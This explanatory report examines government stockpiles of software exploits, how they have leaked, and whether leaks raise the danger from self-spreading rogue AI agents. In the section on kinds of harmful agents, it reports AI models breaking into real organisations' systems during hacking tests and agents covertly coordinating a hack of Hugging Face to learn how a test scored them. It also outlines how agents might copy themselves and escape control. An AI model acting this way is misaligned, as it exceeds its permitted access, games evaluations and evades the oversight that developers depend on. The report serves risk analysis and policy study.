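# State stockpiles of software exploits and the danger from self-spreading AI agents

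## The terms and the argument in outline

A state stockpile of software exploits is a government's secret collection of software flaws, and working tools for exploiting them, that its spies, soldiers and police can use to get into other people's computers. Outsiders know most about the US National Security Agency's (NSA) stockpile, because part of it leaked. Halstead and Righetti (2026) recount in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study for the research group GovAI, how a group called the Shadow Brokers published NSA exploits in April 2017. Within two months, attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging computer worms on record.

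People have mostly argued about stockpiles with criminals and rival states in mind. AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. An agent that copies itself from machine to machine, with nobody in charge of it, could also use a leaked exploit. Do stockpiles make that danger worse? If so, should governments tell software makers about more of the flaws they keep secret, or tell them sooner? The answers depend on several separate claims, which involve some technical terms.

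### Flaws, exploits, patches and worms

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid. Suppose a company has sold the same front-door lock to ten million households, and a mistake in its design lets someone open it with a sharp tap in the right spot. That mistake is a vulnerability.

An exploit is a working tool that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Halstead and Righetti stress that finding a vulnerability and building an exploit call for different skills, and someone may know about a flaw for months without managing to build a working exploit for it.

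As long as the lock company does not know about the mistake, the flaw is called a zero-day, because the company has had zero days to fix it. Once the mistake becomes public, it is a known flaw. (Security researchers also use the term "n-day", where n is the number of days since the maker found out.) The company can then design a patch, a change that removes the vulnerability. Here the patch would be a small replacement part that the company posts to every customer. Designing the part takes time, and many households will not fit it when it arrives, so burglars may be able to use a known flaw for years on doors that have not been fixed.

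A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Some worms need a person to do something on each machine, such as open an email attachment. The worst worms need no such help, and Halstead and Righetti call the exploits that make them possible "elite exploits". An elite exploit works without any action by the victim, lets the attacker run programs remotely with at least an administrator's powers, and is effective against more than ten million systems.

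### Why governments keep flaws secret

An intelligence service that wants to read a foreign ministry's correspondence needs a way in that the ministry's defenders are not watching for, and a zero-day is one of the best. Armed forces want to be able to disable an opponent's equipment; the standard example is the Stuxnet worm, which attacked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Police forces have a similar problem on a smaller scale when they have a warrant and a suspect's phone but cannot unlock it.

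In 2017 Rob Joyce, then the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, defended keeping at least some flaws secret for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017). He also thought the federal government had a vital responsibility to weigh risk against benefit for each flaw it discovered. The US does this through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP).

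The foreign minister and the local hospital use the same software. A government can't have the vendor fix a flaw for the hospital alone, because a patch goes to every customer, including the minister. Retention, the decision to keep a flaw secret, therefore leaves every user of that software exposed to anyone else who learns of the flaw. Someone else may find it independently, which specialists call rediscovery, or a thief or an insider may take the government's own copy.

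The alternative is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker first, so that a patch can be ready before the public learns of the flaw. This also has drawbacks. The government loses a way into systems that run the software, and attackers can learn of the flaw from the announcement and exploit it on systems whose owners haven't yet installed the patch.

Besides exploits, a state that breaks into computers will keep target lists, which are records of the machines or organisations it has broken into or means to break into. In the lock example, a target list is a notebook of addresses, some with a note that the back window is already open. The notebook is useful to a thief even if the hammer no longer works.

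### Three kinds of harmful AI agent

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system that can adapt as it works through complex tasks, use tools and act on its environment to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. An agent might create files, do things on the web or hand part of the job to other agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that deployment of agents rose sharply during 2025 and kept rising into early 2026, and that agents also came to do more unsupervised over the same period.

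Talk of "dangerous AI agents" tends to run together three situations that have little in common beyond the software.

In one, a criminal or a state uses the agent as a tool, and a person chooses the victim. Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers later operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people had tried to use Claude for hacking, fraud, surveillance and other harms.

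In another, nobody means any harm, and the agent does it while taking a legitimate task too far. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that reached the internet during tests of their hacking ability and got into the real systems of three organisations. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

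OpenAI had a larger incident of the same sort. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents used an unauthorized message board over several days to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how a test was scoring them. During such incidents, the agents are rogue agents, meaning they act outside the control of their developer and operator. But they run on the developer's own computers, and the developer can switch them off.

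The remaining case is an agent that is both rogue and self-propagating. It sustains itself outside anyone's control and sets up working copies of itself on other machines. Bengio and colleagues reserve the phrase "loss of control" for situations about this serious, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

Copying itself is harder for an AI agent than for a worm. A worm is usually a small program that runs on whatever machine it lands on. An agent needs hardware strong enough to run its model, and it must either bring the model's weights (the very large set of numbers that training produces) or have access to them. RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides self-copying into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, setting up a copy on new computers, and persisting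 there for long periods. But unlike an ordinary worm, an agent can change its approach when the old one stops working.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale, devised by Charlotte Stix and colleagues, that helps distinguish overreach from this last case. The scale grades a loss of control by how severe the consequences are and how hard they are to interrupt. "Deviation" is low on both counts, "bounded" loss of control is severe but people can stop it, and "strict" loss of control is severe and persistent. The break-ins during tests in 2026 look like deviation or, on a harsher reading, bounded loss of control. A self-propagating agent that did serious damage and nobody could recall would be a strict loss of control.

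The likelihood of such an agent is still disputed. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they assessed support opposite conclusions. But their assessment only covers systems up to mid-2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

These categories can overlap. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, distinguishes between people deliberately releasing a self-copying agent and an agent copying itself on its own initiative. The second kind of agent faces extra barriers because it has to take or recreate its own weights and may need specialised hardware. But a criminal who releases a self-copying agent and then can't call it back has also produced a rogue agent, whatever the intention.

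The differences between these cases still matter. Experts interviewed about Palisade's work for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals with AI agents than about AI acting on its own. If they are right, that is a reason to keep exploits out of criminals' hands, though this reason predates AI agents. Police can arrest a criminal, and a company can shut down an overreaching agent on its own servers. With a self-propagating rogue agent, there may be nobody to arrest and no single machine to unplug, so the danger depends heavily on how many computers it can enter. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such systems from public information, therefore treats the rogue agent as a new category of threat actor and sets aside AI under human direction. It also cautions that AI systems do not have intentions in the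 way people do. Words like "initiative" and "aim" are shorthand for how the systems behave.

### The stockpile argument

The case that state stockpiles raise the danger from rogue agents, and that governments should cut them, has six premises.

1. States hold exploits and target lists that others lack. If any competent criminal group had tools as good, there would be nothing special about the state's collection.

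2. Some of these will leak. "Leak" covers theft, publication by an insider and capture by someone who sees the exploit in use. The premise does not require that most of a stockpile gets out, since a single elite exploit might be enough.

3. Exploits of this kind are the main thing that mass self-spreading lacks. The premise borrows from Halstead and Righetti, who identify elite exploits as the primary bottleneck to worms that destroy or encrypt data on a large scale. Their study deals with worms that people release and that cannot rewrite themselves afterwards, so the stockpile argument has to extend the finding to agents, with their weights and their appetite for hardware.

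4. A rogue agent could obtain and use them. Obtaining might be as simple as downloading what someone else has published, or as hard as breaking into wherever the exploits are. Using them means getting them to work against real machines, some of which have patches by then.

5. It could not soon get equally good ones by other means. The agent might find flaws itself, buy exploits, or make do with known flaws on unpatched machines. If any of these served it just as well, the stockpile would add nothing.

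6. Earlier disclosure would remove more danger than it creates, and would be worth the intelligence lost. This is really two comparisons. One sets the machines that patches protect against the machines that attackers reach because the announcement tipped them off. The other sets whatever safety is left over against the spying, military operations and police work that the government gives up.

Premises 1 to 5 concern the danger, and together they amount to the claim that a world with stockpiles is more exposed to rogue agents than the same world without them. Premise 6 concerns policy. It could be false even if the other five were true, because disclosure might be a poor remedy for the danger or have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits.

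The argument needs all six premises, so it fails if any one of them is false. Even if all six are true, the argument may be too weak to act on, because "some", "main" and "soon" are vague. For example, a stockpile that gives a rogue agent a two-week advantage technically satisfies premise 5 but hardly justifies a change in national policy, while a two-year advantage might.

Premises 4 and 5 are also in tension. An agent has to be capable enough to use a leaked exploit, but not so capable that it can produce its own. There may be a period between those two levels of skill when stockpiles matter a lot to rogue agents. The main disputes include how long that period lasts and whether it has already passed.

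Target lists must be considered separately, because a premise may hold for exploits but not for lists. For example, when a government discloses a flaw, the maker can patch it and the exploit gradually loses its value, but the patch doesn't remove any addresses from a target list. If the lists are a large part of the danger, the remedy is to guard them better or keep fewer of them, and premise 6 is of little help.

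Criminals and foreign intelligence services can use a leaked exploit without any AI, and someone might favour earlier disclosure for that reason alone. So if a premise about rogue agents is false, it doesn't follow that governments should keep their stockpiles. The stockpile argument adds the claim that rogue agents strengthen the case for earlier disclosure.

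## What governments keep secret, and how much

Premise 1 is that states have exploits and target lists that others lack. Testing it means finding out what is in a stockpile and roughly how big it is. Neither is easy, partly because people use "stockpile" for several things that have little in common.

### What is in a stockpile

An agency may know about a flaw without having built an exploit for it. This knowledge can stay valuable for years, until the software's maker finds the flaw or happens to rewrite that part of the program. RAND, a US research organisation, found that zero-day exploits had stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery, according to Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*. Someone who stole only a description of the flaw would still have to build the exploit, which has traditionally taken an expert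 months or longer.

A finished exploit is more dangerous in the wrong hands than knowledge of the flaw alone, because its user doesn't have to understand it. In 2016 the FBI paid to use a tool that opened a mass shooter's iPhone. The bureau had little idea how the tool worked, according to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* by the Columbia University researcher Jason Healey (2016). But a finished exploit can stop working while the flaw is still secret, because it has to fit the current version of the software. *From Chaos to Capability*, a paper by DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus based on a meeting of thirty experts in October 2025, reports that a single Apple update often forces whole teams of exploit developers to rework their products.

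An implant is a program that spies leave on a machine so that they can come back. It stays useful until the machine is taken out of service or the owner notices it. An outsider normally can't do much with an installed implant without the means to control it. Someone who stole a copy of the software could put it on other machines, but they would first need a way into them.

Stolen usernames and passwords take almost no skill to use. They may work for years, or stop working the same day if the owner changes them.

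A target list loses value slowly, as owners clean up or replace the machines on it. Anyone can read one, but the list alone doesn't give access to the machines.

The public estimates of stockpile size cover only zero-days, so they miss much of what a state can do. Several people at the October 2025 meeting said that attackers can often get similar results at very little cost by using stolen passwords and human error.

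### Dozens, hundreds or thousands?

At the Def Con hacker conference in 2016, Healey asked the audience how many flaws they thought the NSA was holding. Some people raised a hand for thousands and most for hundreds, but nobody did for dozens, which was Healey's own answer. "I was shocked," he told them, according to Hackett (2016), in *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe*.

Healey based his estimate on interviews, public documents and budgets. He first estimated how many flaws the US government as a whole kept each year. For the years before 2014, when the NSA largely made its own decisions, he put the number in the dozens. Former officials had said they kept flaws only rarely, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed a $25.1 million budget for buying them, which Healey took to imply between 50 and 250 flaws a year. The White House took charge of the decisions in 2014, and Healey put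 the number for the years after that in single digits. His main evidence was a press report that the government kept about two of the roughly 100 flaws it reviewed in one year, probably 2015.

He then estimated the total stockpile from the yearly intake. He assumed that the government "burns" about half its stock each year, because using a flaw reveals it, and that software makers or other attackers find another 25 percent. He also assumed that an unused flaw has a half-life of about a year and that a used one lasts about 300 days. With losses this heavy, he found it hard to get a total much above 50 or 60.

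A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a government adds 36 flaws a year, and each flaw in its stock has a 50 percent chance of not being burned that year and a 75 percent chance of not being discovered. On average, 37.5 percent of the stock survives each year, so the total levels off at 36 ÷ 0.625, or about 58. If the government then adds only eight a year, the total falls to about 19 within two years.

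The result depends heavily on these inputs. With RAND's average life of 6.9 years in place of Healey's loss rates, an intake of 36 flaws a year builds up to about 250. With an intake of 250 a year, the top of Healey's budget range, the total passes 1,700. That total is unlikely, since Healey thought so high an intake improbable even before 2014. But a stockpile in the "dozens" requires both a low intake and fast losses, and outsiders can't verify either. Healey had only "moderate confidence" in the total.

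Healey looked for evidence that he was wrong. A leaked catalogue of NSA hacking tools contained only 50 items. Researchers counted 40 or 54 zero-days that attackers had used in 2015, depending on the method, and Healey argued that many more would have turned up if the US, China, Russia and others were each keeping hundreds. The 2015 count is a fairly weak check, because spies try not to get caught and unused flaws don't appear in it.

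Healey's total also leaves out flaws in military and other non-commercial systems, flaws in products from outside the US and its allies, and exploits for known flaws. He published it before the largest Shadow Brokers leak, which came in April 2017, and warned that further releases might raise the estimate.

The danger from a stockpile depends more on which exploits it contains than on how many. A handful of elite exploits could be enough to cause a disaster, while few people would worry about a thousand exploits for obsolete firewalls.

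### The 91 percent figure

In late 2015 the NSA said that, over the years, it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its own review and affected American-made software or software that Americans use. Menn (2015), in *NSA says how often, not when, it discloses software flaws*, reported that the agency was trying to rebut accusations of hoarding. The period the figure covers is unclear, because Nextgov's *NSA chief says agency discloses '91 percent' of zero day bugs* (2015) gave it as the share for the previous year alone.

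The NSA's 91 percent disclosure rate doesn't show how many flaws went undisclosed or when the agency disclosed the rest. The other 9 percent would be nine flaws if the NSA reviewed 100, but 450 if it reviewed 5,000. Current and former officials told Menn that the NSA often used a flaw for its own attacks before telling the software's maker.

The wording also excludes many flaws. The digital-rights group EFF, which sued to get the government's rules released, pointed out that a flaw doesn't count if it never entered the NSA's review. Flaws in products neither made nor used in the US don't count either. According to Healey, a senior NSA official later explained that the retained share also left out flaws the agency considered trivial and flaws in software that its maker no longer updates.

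The remaining 9 percent includes some flaws that software makers had already fixed, so the NSA deliberately kept a smaller share than that.

### Why nobody outside can check

A government can't publish a list of its secret software flaws without making them worthless, but it can publish totals, and US law requires some. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a single page covering fiscal year 2023, was the first to appear. The government disclosed 39 flaws through its review process that year, of which 29 were new and ten were from earlier years and had been reconsidered. The office did not know how many of the 39 the vendors had since patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

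The page doesn't say how many flaws the government reviewed or kept. If it still disclosed 91 percent, 39 disclosures would mean it kept about four, which would fit Healey's single-digit estimate, but no public evidence shows that the share has held. The government must have been holding at least the ten flaws that were reconsidered.

Zetter reports in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that the office should have produced such figures for every year back to 2018 but had made only those for 2023 public. Flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or gets from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding are exempt from the review. Congressional committees receive a classified version, but the office of Senator Ron Wyden, who published the page, told Zetter that this was not enough for proper oversight.

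In the iPhone case, the FBI bought the use of a tool but never had the details of the flaw it exploited. So there may be no complete list, even inside the government, of the flaws its agencies can exploit.

### Where exploits come from

Agencies find some flaws themselves and buy others. In a 2016 talk, Healey said that the NSA prefers to discover its own and the CIA prefers to buy. In the US supply chain that DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus describe, independent researchers find and sell flaws, brokers set prices and control supply, and defence contractors and small specialist firms build and maintain the tools. US Cyber Command, the military's hacking arm, had a budget of about $161 million for "Cyber Weapon Payloads" in fiscal 2025 and an estimated $99 million for 2026. Many of the contracts pay for engineers' time, so dividing a budget by the price of an exploit, as Healey had to do, gives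 only a rough estimate of how many exploits it buys.

Published prices suggest that good exploits are scarce. In 2015 Menn found that some zero-days sold for as little as $50,000, while one broker had agreed to pay $1 million for a way into a fully updated iPhone. Wired-Gov gives a more recent range of a few hundred thousand dollars to several million. Governments would be unlikely to pay this much for something easy to find. But a high price may also reflect strong demand, and it doesn't show how many exploits anyone holds.

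Other buyers may also have some of the exploits in a state's stockpile, which weakens premise 1 in one respect. Zetter explains that a seller will want a non-disclosure agreement when planning to sell the same zero-day to other customers.

AI is now changing the supply of exploits. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports the cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that if software companies use AI to find and patch flaws continuously, governments will have fewer left to exploit. AI also makes the remaining flaws easier to find, for governments and everyone else. The experts who met in October 2025 had not yet seen public leaps from AI in exploit development. By September 2026, *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) was describing an AI-driven flood of vulnerabilities. Healey's count from 2016 is therefore a poor guide to what the US holds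 today.

### Other states

Healey and Daniel write that most governments conduct offensive cyber operations and that the US was among the earliest and most prolific. In 2016 the security analyst Jim Lewis estimated that perhaps 30 countries were acquiring such capabilities. The size of their stockpiles is not publicly known. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, announced that it had disclosed 20 flaws in the first months of 2016 but, like the US, did not say how many it kept. China has an extra source of flaws because it requires companies to report them to the government.

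Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, who had both worked for intelligence agencies before founding security consultancies, argued in 2016 that there was "no clear evidence" that the zero-days Russia and China use overlap with American ones. If each major power does have a largely separate collection, another country's stockpile could leak even if the US disclosed everything it had.

The best evidence that states hold tools others lack comes from the 2017 leak. The Associated Press article *New leak suggests NSA penetrated Mideast banking networks* (2017) quoted the security researcher Matthew Hickey, who had used the leaked material to break into nearly every version of Windows in his lab. So whatever the size of the stockpile, states had exploits in 2017 that others lacked. They probably still do, though AI has made it harder to be sure how far ahead they are.

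### What the leaked target lists contained

The Shadow Brokers published two sets of material that count as target lists, the first on 31 October 2016. Schneier (2016), in *Another Shadow Brokers Leak*, reports that it contained 352 internet addresses and 306 domain names in 49 countries, including 32 university domains and nine government ones. The entries dated from August 2000 to August 2010, but a scan at the time of the leak found some of the servers still active, according to iTnews' *'Shadow Brokers' dumps list of NSA-hacked attack servers*.

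Fortune (2016) described the entries as targets of espionage. The security firm Flashpoint concluded that they were staging servers, machines that hackers take over and use against other targets. If Flashpoint is right, many of the owners were bystanders, some in countries friendly to the US.

The second set, in April 2017, concerned banks. Reuters' *Hacker Documents Show NSA Tools for Breaching Global Money Transfer System* (2017) reported signs in the files that the NSA had reached Swift, the system banks use to send each other payment instructions, through service bureaux in the Middle East and Latin America. These companies run client banks' connections to Swift. IBTimes UK reported that the files included lists of computers along with usernames and passwords.

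Sources disagree about how much of this was genuine or current. According to Swift's *Media FAQ* (2017), the allegations dated back to 2013 and there was no sign that anyone had compromised Swift's own network. FCW's *Shadow Brokers leak trove of NSA hacking tools* (2017) reported that one of the bureaux denied being hacked and said the material was obsolete and came from a server it had retired in 2013. The security researcher Matt Suiche replied, in effect, that nobody could have got such details without breaking in.

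Publishing a list like this can harm the owners of the listed machines, who face new intruders if they never closed the original way in. Clients of a service bureau are exposed through a company whose security they don't control. The owner of a staging server may be blamed for attacks that someone else launched from it. Publication also harms the state that made the list, because its victims and rivals learn which machines it broke into.

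But owners can also benefit. Nextgov's *The Shadow Brokers Post List of Allegedly Hacker Servers* (2016) reports that security experts noted organisations could search the first list for their own names. Organisations get no such warning while a list stays secret.

Premise 1 is almost trivially true of target lists, since few people besides the intruder have a record of the break-ins. The lists' value to anyone else is less certain and depends mostly on their age. The entries in both leaked sets were years old, and a list from last month would be much more useful to a thief.

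## How state exploits have leaked

Premise 2 is that some of these exploits and target lists will leak. Several leaks are on record, so the premise is true in its weakest form. The more important questions are how often leaks happen, how long they go unnoticed, and whether a worm could use the leaked exploits.

### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted a batch of files online and offered to auction the rest. It claimed to have stolen them from the Equation Group, the Russian security firm Kaspersky's name for a team of hackers whom researchers link to the NSA. Schneier wrote in *Major NSA/Equation Group Leak* that the first files were mostly installation scripts, server settings, and exploits for particular routers and firewalls. Some of the tools' names also appear in the documents Edward Snowden leaked.

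The auction failed. eWeek's *Hacking Group 'ShadowBrokers' Release NSA Exploits, Then Go Dark* gives the asking price as 10,000 bitcoin, but Symantec's *Equation*, written soon after the first post, counted 63 payments totaling about $1,000. Fortune (2016) reported that WikiLeaks said it also had the archive and would publish its own copy. If so, at least two outside parties had the files before the public knew that the NSA had lost anything.

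The group released its first target list in October and then announced that it was quitting, complaining of "not many bitcoins". It came back in April 2017. According to the Norwegian security company mnemonic, it published the password to an encrypted file of tools for Linux and other Unix systems on 8 April. Caudill (2017) thought much of that file was old and of little interest.

The release of 14 April was far more serious. It contained exploits for versions of Windows from XP to Server 2016, a framework for running them, and the banking files about Swift. Chaouki Bekrar, who founded an exploit brokerage, wrote that day that some NSA contractors were upset to see their best exploits exposed. This suggests that part of the collection came from outside suppliers. Microsoft had patched most of the Windows flaws in March, after the NSA warned it, but many computer owners still had not installed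 the patch when WannaCry and NotPetya spread.

Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the files. The group claimed to have hacked the NSA, and Schneier dated the hack to 2013, three years before the first post. *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*, a case summary by De Tomas Colatin, cites a Reuters report from September 2016 that investigators were examining an NSA operative's "mistake". That could mean the thieves never had to enter the agency's network. Suspicion also fell on insiders. Two weeks after the first post, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had taken home a huge quantity of classified files, but prosecutors never charged him with passing anything to the group.

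Many people suspected Russia of publishing the files. The national-security blog emptywheel noted that the first post came a few weeks after the release of emails stolen from the Democratic National Committee, and that the timing of later posts seemed to track developments in that affair. If Russia was responsible, the posts may have been a threat to expose more should the US retaliate. But the evidence is only a coincidence of dates, and it concerns who published the files, not how they got out. Russian spies could have obtained them through a careless operative or a disloyal contractor as easily as through a break-in.

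The right policy depends on how exploits leak. Better security at headquarters protects against break-ins there and, to some extent, against insiders, but it does little to stop an operative from leaving tools on a machine in the field.

### Vault 7

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing documents and code from the CIA's hacking unit under the name Vault 7. An insider had taken the material in 2016. According to a Washington Post article quoted in Schneier's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*, the CIA learned of the theft about a year later, from the WikiLeaks publication. Without it, the agency might not have known the tools were gone.

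Joshua Schulte, a software engineer who had worked in the unit, stood trial for the theft. A jury in 2020 could not agree on the main charges, but a second jury convicted him in 2022. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, partly for unrelated crimes.

Outsiders know an unusual amount about this case because the CIA investigated itself and prosecutors used part of its report as evidence. Senator Ron Wyden obtained a redacted excerpt and released it in 2020. According to the Office of Sen. Ron Wyden's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, the CIA's report called the theft "the largest data loss in CIA history". The agency couldn't tell how much it had lost. Infosecurity Magazine's *CIA Report Slammed Agency's Security as "Woefully Lax"* puts the loss between 180 gigabytes and 32 terabytes, and explains that the network holding much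 of the data had no user monitoring.

The CIA unit whose hacking tools leaked as Vault 7 had failed at basic security. According to FCW's *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks* (2020), staff shared administrator passwords and could use thumb drives without restriction, and the unit did not separate its tools from one another. The Hill's *Newly unclassified report finds CIA security failures led to massive 2017 breach* quotes the investigators' explanation that the unit had put building cyber weapons ahead of securing its own systems. The unit had also neglected to prepare "mitigation packages" in case its tools became public.

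An agency's failure to plan for a leak affects everyone who uses the vulnerable software. With a plan ready, the agency can warn the makers of the affected products within hours of learning about a leak, instead of having to work out what it has lost while other people are already reading the files.

The leak forced the CIA to shut down some intelligence operations and exposed its techniques to foreign adversaries, but no attack on the scale of WannaCry followed. A very large leak can seriously harm the agency it came from and do comparatively little harm to the public, depending on what is in it.

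### Copying an exploit after its use

An exploit is useful only when run against someone's computer, and the victim may record the attack. If the victim is another state's intelligence service, it may rebuild the exploit from the recording.

In 2019, Symantec described a possible leak of NSA hacking tools. A group it calls Buckeye was using Double Pulsar, an NSA-linked tool, by March 2016, about 13 months before the Shadow Brokers released it. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) ties the group to China. According to Symantec's *Buckeye*, the group's variants differed from those the Shadow Brokers released, so they probably came from another source. Buckeye used them together with a Windows zero-day, and someone kept using the exploit and tools after the group seemed to disappear in 2017.

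Symantec suggested that Buckeye might have built its own version from traces in captured network traffic, possibly after watching an attack. It might instead have broken into a poorly secured Equation Group server, MSSP Alert reports. Symantec found no evidence connecting Buckeye with the Shadow Brokers.

The Israeli security firm Check Point described a clearer case in 2021. Its paper *Jian* reports that the Chinese-affiliated group APT31 cloned an Equation Group tool called EpMe in 2014 and used the copy, which Check Point named Jian, from at least 2015. Both versions exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft did not yet know about. Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017 after the defence company Lockheed Martin reported an attack, which hints that APT31 was using the copy against an American target.

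The Shadow Brokers' files also exposed EpMe in 2017, according to TechTarget's *Chinese APT used stolen NSA exploit for years*. The exploit had therefore leaked twice, and the public did not learn of the first leak for about seven years.

A Chinese group had been using Jian, its copy of an American zero-day, for at least a year when Aitel and Tait argued in 2016 that there was no clear evidence of overlap between American zero-days and those of Russia and China. Because the group copied the exploit, Aitel and Tait's argument may still hold for flaws that two teams find independently. But a government that discloses a flaw takes it away from copiers too.

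Healey's estimate of the stockpile treats a used exploit as more or less spent. That is right when a software maker notices the attack, because everyone then gets a patch, but a rival spy agency that notices has every reason to keep quiet and copy the exploit. The flaw then stays open, with two states exploiting it.

Physical security and loyal staff don't prevent this kind of leak. An agency can only reduce the risk by using its exploits less often or against fewer of the capable targets, which are the ones it most wants zero-days for. EpMe, however, was of limited value to a worm because it gave an attacker higher privileges only on a machine the attacker had already entered. The worm would have needed a separate exploit to get in.

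### An insider who sold to a Russian broker

Between 2022 and 2025, Peter Williams stole eight exploit components from his employer, Trenchant, and sold them to a Russian broker, Operation Zero. Trenchant belongs to the US defence contractor L3Harris and makes exploits for the US government and its allies. Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, rose to general manager of Trenchant.

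In *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, Zetter reconstructs the sales from court documents. Williams contacted the broker in April 2022 under the name John Taylor and agreed to sell a first exploit for about $240,000. Later contracts raised the promised total to more than $4 million, of which prosecutors could trace about $1.3 million in payments. Some contracts also paid for support after the sale to keep the exploits working as the software changed.

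Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet. Williams had legitimate access to that network and carried the files out on a portable drive.

Trenchant did not notice for two and a half years. In October 2024 the FBI told the company that a foreign broker had some of its products, according to Zetter's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. Trenchant opened an internal investigation and had Williams supervise the person running it. One of Williams's subordinates lost his job. Williams sold one more exploit in June 2025, knowing that the FBI was investigating. He confessed in August after agents showed him his contracts and payment receipts.

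Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets, and a judge sentenced him in February 2026 to 87 months in prison. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, the tools would have let Russia get into millions of devices. The court later ordered him to pay the companies $10 million, while prosecutors had wanted $35 million, according to Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*.

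US officials say Operation Zero resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user. Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians. Where the tools went after that isn't public, and prosecutors have never identified the software the tools targeted.

This case is arguably not a leak from a state stockpile, since no government agency lost the files. Williams's lawyer argued that the exploits were commercial products rather than classified government tools, and that Williams had picked those he thought least likely to do harm. But a leaked exploit is just as dangerous to users when it comes from a supplier, so a government that buys exploits depends on the security of every company that supplies them.

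### Coruna

Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones, contains the most widely used exploits that may have come from a state's supplier. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), published in March, describes 23 exploits that together covered iPhone software versions released from September 2019 to December 2023.

Google tracked the Coruna kit through three successive users in 2025. In February it captured part of the kit being used by a customer of a surveillance company. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put the whole kit on a large number of fake financial sites to steal cryptocurrency. Google said it was "unclear" how the kit had passed between these users, but thought its spread suggested a market in second-hand exploits.

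The criminals got the exploits from somebody else but seem to have written and added their own software for stealing money. Some comments in that software's code looked to Google as though a language model had written them.

Google doesn't name the developer of Coruna. Rocky Cole, a co-founder of the mobile security firm iVerify, said in a webinar that it was very likely the work of a nation state and very likely made "by or for the U.S. government". He later called an American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet", according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). The developers documented the code at length in native-level English, which fits a British or Australian origin as well as an American one.

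The other evidence comes from Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that Kaspersky discovered in 2023 on its own employees' iPhones. Coruna exploits two of the same flaws. Kaspersky at first thought this was too little to connect the two, because different developers can exploit the same flaw. But after comparing the code, Kaspersky (2026) concluded that Coruna was an updated version of the Triangulation framework and that the same author had written the central exploits in both. Two of those exploits were written after Kaspersky exposed the campaign, so the developers had kept working.

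That is good evidence of a common author, though it comes from a single company that was itself a victim, and it doesn't identify the author. Russian officials blamed the NSA for Triangulation, but they have an obvious interest in doing so, and Kaspersky names no state. An American government supplier is a plausible source for Coruna, and perhaps the most likely one, but nobody has published proof. The public record also doesn't show that Williams sold any part of Coruna.

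Coruna may also have leaked without being stolen. A company that sells to several governments might have sold it to one that passed it on, or a broker might have resold it as the exploits aged. How it leaked makes some difference for policy, because controls on resale address a different problem from controls on theft.

By November 2026 the kit was in wide criminal use. *An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes groups spreading Coruna and a similar kit, DarkSword, through adverts and compromised websites. A new version of DarkSword had appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week of researchers disclosing the kit. One network that sold web traffic to such a group reached sites with an estimated 135 million monthly visits, but the researchers did not report how many phones were infected. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) links another operation, which uses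 exploits from the same two families, to more than 480 advertising domains and targets in over 47 countries.

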